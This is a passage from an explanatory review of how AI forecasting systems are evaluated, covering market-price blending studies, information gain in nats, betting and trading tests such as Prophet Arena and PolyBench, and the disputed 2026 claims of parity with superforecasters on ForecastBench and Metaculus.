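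To find out what the system added to the market, the researchers blended its forecasts with market prices, using weights between 0 and 1. They scored the blend on each forecast using weights fitted to all the others. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system got a weight of 0.87 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00). The blend scored 0.079, worse than the system alone at 0.075, so adding the market price didn't help. The published weight and scores imply that the blend would have scored about 0.075 if the researchers had fitted and tested it on the same questions. With only 76 questions, testing a blend on the data used to fit it can make it look that much better than it is.

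The system's forecasts on those questions may also not have been independent of the market price. Its headline score of 0.075 matches that of the version with the market price in its prompt, while the version without it scored 0.085. If the weight of 0.87 was given to forecasts made with the price, it isn't surprising that adding the price again didn't help.

The researchers then built a harder test from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each. The market scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126, which is 14% worse because lower scores are better. The system still got a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) in the blend, which scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone.

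Leakage is a bigger danger to this result than to an ordinary score. If a search reveals the outcome, the AI gains information that the market price lacks, and this looks like a contribution to the blend. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of the system's search results contained later information. Their checks on ForecastBench questions suggested that this had almost no effect on accuracy, but they didn't report the same checks for the blend with liquid markets. Leakage was severe for another model they tried, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0.108 on the harder questions, better than the market, but 17% of its searches leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

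A small live test in August 2025 avoided the problem by having the system forecast open markets with prediction-market sites blocked. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The result is encouraging, but with so few questions the difference could easily be luck.

### Measuring added information in nats

Vaticinus reached a much more negative conclusion in June 2026. It analyzes 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, made by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On average, a model added about 0.001 nats to the market price. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the one round with human forecasts.

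The analysis scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, measured in units called nats. An improvement of 0.09 nats means this probability rose by about 9% on average. If the market gave the actual outcome 70%, that would be like raising it to nearly 77%. An improvement of 0.001 nats would raise it to 70.07%.

The method is a more flexible kind of blend. It predicts the probability p of the event from the market price g and the AI's forecast f, using log odds:

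logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ logit(g) + β₂ logit(f),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The analysis fits this equation once with the AI's forecast and once without it. The added information is the average improvement in the logarithmic score.

Vaticinus found that β₂, the weight on an AI's forecasts that an encompassing test examines, is too noisy to rank AIs with the number of questions in a round. It split the questions at random into halves and ranked the entries on each half. Rankings by Brier score correlated at 0.87 between the halves, but rankings by β₂ correlated at only 0.22. The weight is especially unstable when an AI copies the market, because g and f are then nearly the same number and weight can shift between them with almost no change in the equation's predictions. The improvement in the logarithmic score doesn't have that problem, but it is also too noisy to rank individual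 entries, with a correlation of 0.09, so Vaticinus uses it only for averages over large groups.

These averages need a correction, because adding even a useless variable to an equation improves its fit. For N questions, the expected improvement from a useless forecast is about 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. The newest rounds had the fewest resolved questions, so without a correction the newest models would have looked better for that reason alone. Subtracting 1/(2N) reduced the models' average from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats. As a check, Vaticinus fitted the equation to half the questions in the July 2024 round and found an improvement of −0.001 nats on the other half.

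The corrected figure didn't rise as models improved and, if anything, fell by about 0.004 nats a year. Systems entered by outside teams, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.004 nats, but the average dropped to about zero when Vaticinus left out their best round.

The same correction lowered the superforecasters' average from 0.109 to 0.091 nats. The average covers 23 people who each answered at least 20 market questions, drawn from 56 different questions. On those 56 questions, superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so superforecasters probably added more, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

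Several features of the round could have inflated their figure. The superforecasters could use news more recent than the reference price, while most of the models could not. The superforecasters also read one another's forecasts, so what each of them added includes some of the others' judgment. The correction of 1/(2N) is an approximation for large samples, and each person answered only about 28 questions, too few for the split-half check. Vaticinus reasonably treats the human result mainly as evidence that its method can detect added information when there is some. The 75-to-1 ratio it reports between superforecasters and models is much less reliable.

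Vaticinus builds its own forecasting systems, and a finding that general-purpose models add little could help it sell those systems. Its data are public, and others can check the calculations using its released code.

### Why the results differ

The studies report their results on different scales. When the blended forecast is well calibrated, an improvement in nats corresponds to a Brier improvement at most half as large, so 0.001 nats corresponds to at most 0.0005 on the Brier scale. The gains in the other three studies are at least five times that size.

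| Study | What the AI could see | Forecast already available | Gain from adding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Dated news articles | Crowds on five platforms | 0.003 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | The question only | Markets, crowds and statistical models | 0.0025 |
| *AIA Forecaster* | Its own searches | Liquid markets | 0.005 |
| Vaticinus | Usually the question, sometimes news or the price | ForecastBench market prices | 0.0005 at most |

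Market liquidity explains some of the differences. Tiwari and colleagues found a gain of 0.0037 on Manifold but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the interval included zero. But studies use "liquid" loosely. *AIA Forecaster* required only 5,000 traded contracts, which at a dollar or less each could total under $5,000. The prices that Vaticinus calls liquid include Metaculus forecasts, which involve no trading. Liquidity also can't explain why Tiwari and colleagues found a gain of 0.003 on 912 crowd questions that came from ForecastBench itself.

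Search access probably matters more for busy markets. A model without access to news can correct a price that doesn't reflect a base rate, but it can't account for yesterday's court ruling. Bridgewater's system could search for such news, which may be why it got a third of the weight on markets where a model without search might have got almost none. But search isn't always enough to match a market, since all the models that Tao and colleagues tested with search results recorded in advance were less accurate than the market price.

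The choice of models also affects the results. Vaticinus averages over 342 combinations of model and prompt, including old models and many that had seen the price, so its figure describes a typical entry. Tiwari and colleagues combined four models, which can add more than any one of them when their errors differ, because the errors partly cancel. Neither study shows what the best current systems add. The Vaticinus data end in May 2026, and none of the four studies includes GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026.

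How researchers estimate the weights also matters. Vaticinus fits a separate equation to each entry in each round, often with fewer than 100 questions in recent rounds, and has to subtract a correction larger than the effect it is meant to detect. Tiwari and colleagues learn a few weights from thousands of questions, which makes a small but steady contribution easier to detect.

The three studies with clear gains are also all backtests, whereas Vaticinus used forecasts made before the outcomes. Some of the gains in the backtests may therefore come from leakage. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out contamination.

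Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some live evidence also suggests that AI contributes. Cassi's May 2026 entry on ForecastBench scored better than the due-date price. An AI that beats a price must be adding something to it, although luck could account for part of that result. A more convincing test would use live forecasts from the best current systems, fit the blending weights on earlier rounds and score the blends on later ones.

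### When the market is not the best reference

All of these figures depend on the forecast already available. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the AI models that added almost nothing to Polymarket prices improved the statistical models' forecasts by 0.0047. For some questions, people also have a better forecast than a market price.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compares prices from 16 Polymarket markets on US flu hospitalisations between January and May 2026 with forecasts from FluSight. FluSight is a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that combines forecasts from many research groups' models. The market ranked in the bottom quarter against the individual models, and the combined FluSight forecast beat it on every measure.

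The researchers then blended the market with the combined forecast. The market had no weight in the best blend under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under a third measure, which also depends on how far a forecast is from the actual number, the market's weight was 0.18, but the score improved only from 1.885 to 1.873. They fitted the weights to the same 16 markets they used for scoring. That would normally make the market look more useful than it was, so the zero weights are more convincing.

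Sixteen weeks of one flu season is a small sample, and the markets had little trading, about $15,000 to $25,000 in an average week. Some prices were plainly wrong. The markets asked about the season's cumulative hospitalisation rate, which can't go down, yet the first one put 7.84% of its probability on values below the rate already reported. The researchers also averaged each market's score over its whole life. They argue that this favours the market, because its later prices could reflect newer data than FluSight had. However, any prices from before the FluSight forecast would have reflected older data.

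Markets do better than expert models in some other fields. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports one such case, so a user can't assume that either kind of forecast is the stronger reference.

The flu result matters for judging AI because an AI can read FluSight too. An AI that repeated the latest FluSight forecast would appear to add a lot of information to the market price, and the best blend of the AI's forecast and the price might give the price no weight. All of that information would have come from the research groups. Similarly, an AI that copied a newer market price could appear to add information to an older one.

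A gain over the market price shows only that the AI did not simply copy that price. To show that the AI contributed its own judgment, researchers would also have to account for the other forecasts it could have read. On a flu question, they would test whether adding the AI's forecast improves a blend of FluSight and the latest market price.

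## Betting against the market as a test

Researchers can also test whether an AI's forecasts add information to market prices by having it bet at those prices. They don't need to hide the prices from the AI, because copying them earns nothing. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a contract on it costs 70 cents. A buyer gains 30 cents with probability 0.7 and loses 70 cents with probability 0.3, so the expected profit is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = 0 cents. With trading costs, the buyer loses money on average.

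### What one trade costs

Exchanges have separate prices for buying and selling. Suppose traders can buy a contract at 71 cents and sell it at 69 cents, and the exchange charges a fee of 1 cent. Buying then costs 72 cents and makes money on average only if the event's chance is above 72%. Betting against the event costs 31 cents plus the fee, or 32 cents, and makes money on average only if the event's chance is below 68%. Between 68% and 72%, neither bet is profitable on average.

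An AI that puts the chance at 75% should buy at 72 cents. If its estimate is right, it gains an average of 3 cents per contract, or about 4%. If the true chance is 71%, the AI was right that the midpoint price of 70 cents was too low, but it still loses an average of 1 cent per contract. To make money on average, the AI's estimate has to differ from the midpoint by more than 2 percentage points, and the true chance has to differ by more than 2 points in the same direction.

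One trade is very weak evidence, because the buyer either gains 28 cents or loses 72. If the true chance is 75%, the expected profit is 3 cents and the standard deviation is about 43 cents. The AI would need about 830 unrelated trades like this before its expected profit per trade was twice the standard error.

### How profit relates to accuracy

An AI can profit from betting against the market even if its probabilities are badly exaggerated, because they only have to be on the same side of the price as the true chance. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives an example in which the true chance is 60% and the price is 50 cents. An AI that answers 45% has a better expected Brier score than one that answers 90% (0.2625 against 0.33). But the first AI bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second bets on it and gains 10 cents.

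Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out the general relationship between accuracy and profit. For a yes-or-no question, let q be the price, p the AI's forecast and y the outcome. If the AI buys p − q contracts, or bets against the event when p is below q, its profit before costs is

(p − q)(y − q) = ½ [(q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)²].

The first two terms in the brackets give the AI's improvement on the price's Brier score. The third is the squared difference between the AI's forecast and the price, which can't be negative. An AI with a better average Brier score than the market therefore makes money with these bets before costs, and an AI with a slightly worse score can make money too. An AI that copies the price has p = q and never bets.

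The average of the left-hand side is −M, where M is the quantity that determined the AI's best weight in a blend with the market. Bets of this size therefore make money before costs exactly when the AI's best weight is positive. On the three invented questions used earlier to explain blending, the AI had a worse Brier score than the market but would have earned an average of 1.7 cents per question.

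### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses questions from Kalshi. Every model gets the latest Kalshi prices and the same news, which GPT-4o finds by searching the web. In a test on 100 events, models that saw only the market data had Brier scores nearly as good as those that saw the news as well. A good Brier score on Prophet Arena may therefore depend a lot on the market data.

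The benchmark also calculates the average payout from betting an imaginary dollar on each market, on whichever side looks cheaper given the model's forecast. The first results covered 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, but got back 94 cents per dollar. None of the 23 model versions broke even, and the highest payout was 98 cents, for Claude Opus 4.1.

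An artificial forecaster that repeated the market price got back 90 cents. It had no reason to bet, but the rule required a bet on every market. The rule as written breaks ties in favour of Yes, so the loss probably came from trading costs and slightly overpriced Yes contracts.

Betting a dollar every time is also crude. A model stakes as much when it disagrees with the price by one point as when it disagrees by 40. A dollar also buys 50 contracts at 2 cents each, so a few lucky long shots can dominate the average.

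In July 2026, Gu and colleagues simulated bets on 94,453 archived forecasts, with stakes proportional to the gap between the forecast and the market price. Several of them had worked on the original study, and one works for Kalshi's research arm. The forecasts came from 18 entries, some of which were the same model with different prompts. Six entries made a statistically significant profit, led by a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a return of 38.9%. Eight lost money. Five of the six winners were more accurate than the market. The sixth, a version of GPT-5.5, was less accurate but still returned 16.8%, because it disagreed with the price by large amounts and was right often enough.

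A betting return depends on both the forecaster and the betting rule. Claude Fable 5 returned 29.0% with proportional stakes, but the same forecasts would have returned about 2% with equal stakes. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a modest sample, that better rules for choosing and sizing bets improved results with the same forecaster. Gu and colleagues assumed that their simulated bets wouldn't move prices, which is unrealistic for large bets in thin markets.

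### PolyBench

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated purchases more realistically. It recorded 38,666 Polymarket markets between February 6 and 12, 2026, and tested seven models on the 5,097 that had resolved and had both news and an order book (the list of offers to buy and sell). The models saw the news and the order book, and could skip a market. When a model bet, the program spent up to $10, scaled by the model's stated confidence, buying the cheapest contracts first.

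Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6% and Google's Gemini-3-Flash 6.2%, while the other five models lost between 9% and 25%. Gemini was right on 75% of its bets and MiMo on 62%, but MiMo made more money because its winning bets paid better, some returning more than 1,000%.

Neither profit is good evidence of skill. Cheng and colleagues reported Sharpe ratios, here the average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns, of 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even if MiMo had made about 5,100 independent trades, its average return would have been about 0.02 × √5,100, or 1.4, standard errors above zero. Gemini's would have been about 0.7. Many of the markets concerned the same event, so the real uncertainty is larger.

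The profits would also be hard to scale up. Both models' returns shrank as the stake rose towards $1,000 and the program used up the cheapest contracts. The profit formula has no term for exchange fees, which can turn a small gain into a loss. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) included fees when replaying recorded Kalshi trading, and its first results illustrate how an agent without a real advantage can lose money to trading costs.

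### Trading with real money

Live trading removes doubts about whether a simulated order would have been filled. The results so far are mixed. Between January and March 2026, six leading models traded on Kalshi with $10,000 each, and all of them lost between 16% and 31%.

Gu and colleagues had better results in a smaller live test. They gave Gemini 3 Pro web search, current market data and $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after $26.31 in fees, or about a cent for each of its 2,657 contracts. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one account over less than a month.

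The two live trades the researchers describe in detail show what kind of information can be profitable. One contract asked whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. The market put the chance at 66%. Gemini lowered its forecast to 31% after finding that a widely reported order had been signed on April 18, a day too early to count. The president signed none that week, and the agent made $19.23.

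In late March, another contract asked whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large release of oil, so a bet that the reserve would stay above that level cost only 12 cents. Gemini worked out that the official figure was measured at 7 a.m. on Fridays, before the first shipments could affect it. The agent bought 81 contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75.

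In both cases the AI found something the price didn't reflect, and it clearly hadn't copied the market. But its advantage came from reading dates and measurement rules carefully. That skill is useful, though it is weak evidence of whether Gemini could forecast the effects of an oil release better than traders.

### From $35 to $2 million

Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports a claim by the founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, that its system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both claims but acknowledged that the stock market result could be luck.

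If market prices are fair, no betting strategy can raise a trader's expected wealth. Preseen's chance of turning $35 into $2 million would then be at most 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, and trading costs would make it smaller. If tens of thousands of people had tried, one such success would be unsurprising, and we would hear only about the winner. There are probably far fewer AI trading systems than that, so luck alone is a poor explanation if the figures are right.

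That depends on the $35 being all the money at risk. If the founder had put $3,500 across several accounts and mentioned only the successful one, the limit would be about 1 in 570. Alexander relied on the founder's word for this, and an audited record of every account and deposit would show whether it was true. The same calculation gives a limit of 55% for the $200 test by Gu and colleagues, so luck could explain a gain of that size.

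Even if the profit was real, it doesn't show that Preseen's AI has much better judgment than the best humans. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two people, and was about 40th in the summer cup when Alexander wrote. He thinks the best bots and the best humans are too close to tell apart, and explains the profits mainly by speed and diligence. A person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to analyse it, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the profit, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

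A reply, *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, argues that AI will become only slightly better than humans at forecasting, though it doesn't dispute the profits. It says most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. Its author had earlier found that prediction markets were barely better than polls and simple statistical models at predicting film revenues, American football and baseball.

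This is a good argument against expecting huge gains in accuracy on popular questions, but it doesn't rule out large profits elsewhere. Gu and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on January rainfall in Dallas where traders could bet against more than 2 inches for 5 cents, even though less than half an inch had fallen by January 23. Market prices also implied that more than 3 inches was likelier than more than 2 inches, which is logically impossible. Gemini 3 estimated a 22% chance of more than 2 inches, and the final total was below that threshold. In the simulation, the bet returned 1,900%. An AI that checks thousands of obscure markets can find mistakes like this without being unusually good at forecasting elections.

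### What profit and its absence show

Profit is much stronger evidence if the trader commits to the test in advance. The trader would publish the betting rules and starting capital before the first trade, count every account and deposit, and report the result after costs even if it was a loss. If prices were fair, a trader who did this would have at most a 1% chance of multiplying the money by 100 through luck. Sustained profit of that kind would be strong evidence that the AI had information not reflected in the price.

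Researchers would still have to find out what information produced the profit. If the profit disappears when the AI has to wait an hour before each trade, it came from speed, and someone who reads the forecast the next day won't benefit. If most of the profit comes from contracts whose terms differ from what people assume, the forecasts won't help someone who wants to know about the underlying event.

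A lack of profit is much harder to interpret. The AI may have bet too much on its worst forecasts, or costs may have exceeded the gains from a small advantage. The market price may also have left little room for improvement. *Foresight Arena* (2026) predicts that even a good AI would beat the price in a busy Polymarket market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score.

An AI with excellent judgment can also earn nothing if the market's forecasts are just as good. If it reaches the same probabilities as an efficient market without seeing any prices, it will make no more money than an AI that copied the prices, even though it would be far more useful to a company with questions that no market covers.

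## Giving humans and AI the same conditions

A betting test compares an AI with a market price, but most headlines compare AI with people. That comparison is fair only if both worked under the same conditions. They rarely do, and the differences in conditions can matter as much as the accuracy gap that researchers are trying to measure.

### What has to match

A forecaster who sees a crowd forecast has an advantage over one who doesn't, and so does a forecaster who answers later. If a person answers on Monday and an AI on Friday, the AI has four more days of news. Letting people update their forecasts can remove that advantage, but only if they do update.

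The two sides should also combine similar numbers of forecasts. The median of 40 people has an advantage over a single run of a model, as does the average of ten model runs over one person. Some researchers correct forecasts with a statistical formula, such as one that moves every answer further from 50%. If they correct only the AI's forecasts, the AI may win because of the formula.

Two comparisons from 2024 are still widely cited. In the "silicon crowd" study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 925 people. Phan and colleagues claimed that their forecasting bot, 539, had beaten the crowd on Metaculus. The table shows the conditions in these two comparisons and the main later ones.

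| Comparison | Who saw a crowd forecast | Dates | Who could update | Forecasts combined | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Both sides | People in 2024, current AI in 2026, on different questions | People, for nine days | About eight people; AI systems vary | Difficulty adjustment for both |
| *AIA Forecaster* | People, and probably the AI | People in 2024, AI in a later backtest | People | About eight people; ten AI agents | AI only, then both as a check |
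| Metaculus professionals and bots | Professionals saw one another's forecasts | Same questions, within three days | Professionals | Ten people; ten bots | None for either team |
| Silicon crowd | Neither side | Same questions, before the outcomes | Neither side | 925 people; 12 models | None |
| *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* | Traders | Market prices from the end of each model's training data | Traders | A market; 15 models | None for the simple average |
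| 539 | People; unclear for the AI | AI in a backtest | People | A crowd; one AI system | AI only |

### The July 2026 parity claim

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard. Cassi's system was the highest-ranked AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the table the institute posted, which still had the superforecaster median in the top row.

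The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would put Cassi at least that far behind about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14. None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

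A test that finds no difference between an AI and human forecasters doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose an AI's true Brier score is 0.01 worse than the superforecasters', and the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 questions, a one-sided test would miss the AI's disadvantage about three times in four. With 1,000 questions, it would miss it about 6% of the time. The same AI could therefore be "indistinguishable from superforecasters" on a short test and clearly worse on a long one. To make a stronger claim of parity, researchers would need to state in advance what gap is too small to matter and show that the true difference is very probably smaller.

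The institute was fairly careful in its interpretation, saying that many of the systems' 95% intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. The p-values are better evidence than the overlap, because a difference can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap. For example, scores of 0.10 and 0.13, each ±0.02, have overlapping intervals but differ significantly if their errors are independent.

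On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecaster median, which the institute described as a first for any model. An anonymous entry also ranked above the median. Both Cassi and the superforecasters scored better than they would have by copying the market price, so neither was just copying it. However, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was not significant.

### Good Judgment's objections

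Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the claim came with "huge asterisks". It has a commercial interest, but its arguments could still be right, and the institute had already conceded some of them.

The main objection, which the institute acknowledged, is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. For market questions, the institute's extrapolation from those forecasts assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. Cassi's margin is more impressive than the superforecasters' if market prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because some traders use AI, and less impressive if prices have become less accurate. Prices scored worse on the newer questions, but this could be because the traders were worse or because the events were harder to predict. Settling this would require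 people and AI to answer the same questions at the same time.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the company, in which teams did better than individuals. But in the round that Karger and colleagues ran, the superforecasters worked largely alone only until the group stage, about halfway through. Good Judgment's point about updating is stronger, since a client who pays for forecasts gets revisions for months. However, the AI systems couldn't revise their answers either. Running a system again every morning costs much less than reconvening a panel, so a test with continuous updating might help the AI more than the superforecasters.

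ForecastBench's choice of questions is harder to defend. Its examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which Good Judgment considers a question for sports databases. The company gets its own topics from decision-makers, who ask about emerging risks and conflicts with little data. It says AI hasn't matched superforecasters on those questions, though it admits that the sample is small. If superforecasters' advantage is confined to such questions, ForecastBench's results could correctly show parity and still be of little use to those decision-makers.

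Before the July announcement, some superforecasters had also raised the problem of repeated attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes responses to a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But several thought an early win would mean little, partly because developers get a new attempt every two weeks. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

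If 20 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above them through luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice it would be lower, because systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together. The possibility of luck is a good reason to discount Cassi's first place on market questions. It is a less convincing explanation for the overall result, where several systems from different companies were close to the superforecasters.

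Good Judgment's complaint that the top systems may be aggregating market prices needs qualifying, because the superforecasters were also shown those prices. An AI with web access could look up a newer price, but so could a superforecaster who was still working several days after the questions came out. Access to market prices was more equal than most of the other conditions in the comparison.

By early December, the institute had published no results from the superforecaster round it had planned for autumn 2026. In November, Alexander was still citing the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans. A new round would solve the problem of old human forecasts, but Good Judgment says repeating the original design would "merely reset the clock". Good Judgment proposes a continuing public competition with updates, several question formats and topics nominated by decision-makers.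 This would address most of its objections.

### One forecaster against many

An AI could be more accurate than every individual superforecaster on ForecastBench and still be less accurate than the median of their forecasts, because the superforecasters' errors partly cancel out. When the benchmark began, most of its AI entries were single models, so the comparison favoured the humans. Cassi's system uses an ensemble, so the July comparison is closer to one between two groups.

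Comparisons can also favour the AI, because a single bot often combines several forecasts, as a crowd would. In Metaculus's survey of its fall 2025 tournament, winning bots averaged about 28 calls to a language model per question, for research, forecasting, criticism and averaging. Metaculus's own bots are simpler, but they also forecast each question five times and combine the answers.

Averaging repeated runs reduces a model's random variation. If a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, that variation adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected Brier score of a single run. Averaging five separate runs reduces the addition to about 0.0013. Combining different models usually helps more than repeating one, because any mistake that all five runs share stays in the average. A person who answers once doesn't benefit from either kind of averaging.

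Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models five times on each of 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The median of five runs of OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135, which is better than the human crowd's 0.149 in the study by Halawi and colleagues but worse than the public's 0.121 in ForecastBench's first round. Both crowds had answered other questions, and Lu warns that scores from different questions aren't directly comparable. The better comparison was with experienced forecasters whom Metaculus had paid to answer some of the same questions, and they did significantly better than the models.

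The right number of forecasts to average depends on what we want to know. To find out whether a model has better judgment than a person, we should compare the same number of answers from each. Someone choosing which forecast to buy can reasonably compare a system that calls a model 28 times with a single consultant, because those are the products on offer, but they should also compare the prices.

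### A panel and a live market

The silicon crowd study avoided some of these problems by comparing two crowds. As *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* describes it, 12 models and 925 people answered 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament, and the median of the models was statistically indistinguishable from the human crowd. The outcomes could not have leaked because nobody knew them yet. This was an important early result, but 31 questions are only enough to detect a large difference.

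*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, published in July 2026, seems to contradict it. Igor Douven, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, asked 15 models to forecast questions from Manifold that had each attracted at least 75 traders. The models could not search or see prices. On the main set of 208 questions, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, about twice as bad as the market's 0.132 at the beginning of August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. The closing price did even better, at 0.098.

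Douven's explanation is that the two studies used very different human opponents. The 925 people were volunteers who each made a forecast at a single point in time. Traders choose which markets to enter, risk more when they are confident, react to one another and keep responding to news. Suppose the question is whether a small airline will lose its licence. In a panel, most people would not have heard of the airline and would guess, so the median forecast would be close to their guesses. In a market, those people can ignore the question, and a few traders who follow the regulator can set the price. An AI that is as accurate as the panel could therefore still be far less accurate than the market.

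The factor of two depends on an uneven comparison, though. The training data for 13 of the 15 models in the average ended before August 2025, so those models had older information than the market did. About three-quarters of the questions had resolved by August, so their last price before then was the closing price, which traders had set when the answer was often nearly certain. Some models may have learned those outcomes in training, but their scores suggest that they often couldn't recall or use them.

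Comparing each model with the market at the end of that model's training data is fairer, and the market is still more accurate. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. The model scored 0.347, compared with 0.204 for the market at that time (lower is better). The 15 models' scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

These were weak AI forecasters by late-2026 standards. Every model scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, so their answers were badly overconfident. They were prompted to think briefly and couldn't look anything up. The study gives good evidence that averaging many uninformed models doesn't reproduce the information in a market's forecasts, but little evidence about how well a system would forecast if it spent half an hour researching each question.

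It also shows how much the method of combining forecasts matters. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, a simple average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313. Combining the same forecasts with logistic regression, which learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each model, improved the score to 0.241. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Comparing this weighted forecast with a simple average of human forecasts would give the AI side a substantial advantage.

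### Correcting only one side

The 539 claim was an example of this kind of advantage. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Phan and colleagues then improved the bot's score to 0.0934 with a correction called Platt scaling, which they didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts. The bot went from 0.0047 behind the crowd to 0.0018 ahead without any new evidence about the questions.

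Platt scaling replaces a forecast p with a corrected forecast p′ using the equation

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p),

where past questions determine a and b. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and a forecast of 30% becomes 22%. This helps a forecaster who is habitually too cautious. A value of b below 1 does the opposite and helps one who is overconfident.

Crowds often need such a correction as well. Suppose three people would each answer 50% without any evidence, and each has a separate piece of evidence strong enough to raise the answer to 70%. Someone with all three pieces would answer about 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. But the median of the three people's forecasts is only 70%. Moving a crowd's forecast away from 50% can recover some of that lost confidence, though it makes the forecast worse if everyone relied on the same evidence.

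A correction that improved the Metaculus crowd's score by just 0.002 would have erased 539's lead. Corrections can have much larger effects. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016.

Developers can reasonably correct an AI's forecasts before selling or using them, since the correction becomes part of the system and benefits users. But anyone can easily apply the same formula to a public crowd forecast, so a comparison should correct the crowd's forecast too. *AIA Forecaster* did this as a check, and its system stayed slightly ahead of the superforecasters.

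The 539 result had other weaknesses. It was a backtest that relied on search engines' dates, so the bot may have seen later information. Danny Halawi, who led the earlier study of language-model forecasting, reported informally that the result did not hold up on another set of questions.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus keeps the best record of people and AI forecasting the same questions before anyone knew the answers. Its programme, described in *FutureEval*, ranks plain models given a fixed prompt, runs tournaments for developers' bots and pays professional forecasters to answer some of the tournament questions. Metaculus chooses these professionals for their accuracy on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

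Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the conditions of the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professionals had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. However, both groups could look for a market on the same event elsewhere on the web.

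These conditions gave each side an advantage. The professionals could learn from one another, while the bots had the latest news. A professional who answered on the first day and never returned would have missed up to three days of news.

Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best bots, using the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions in the tournament. This was sensible, because choosing them by their scores on the professionals' questions would have picked some that were merely lucky.

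The head-to-head score for each question is

100 × ln(b/h),

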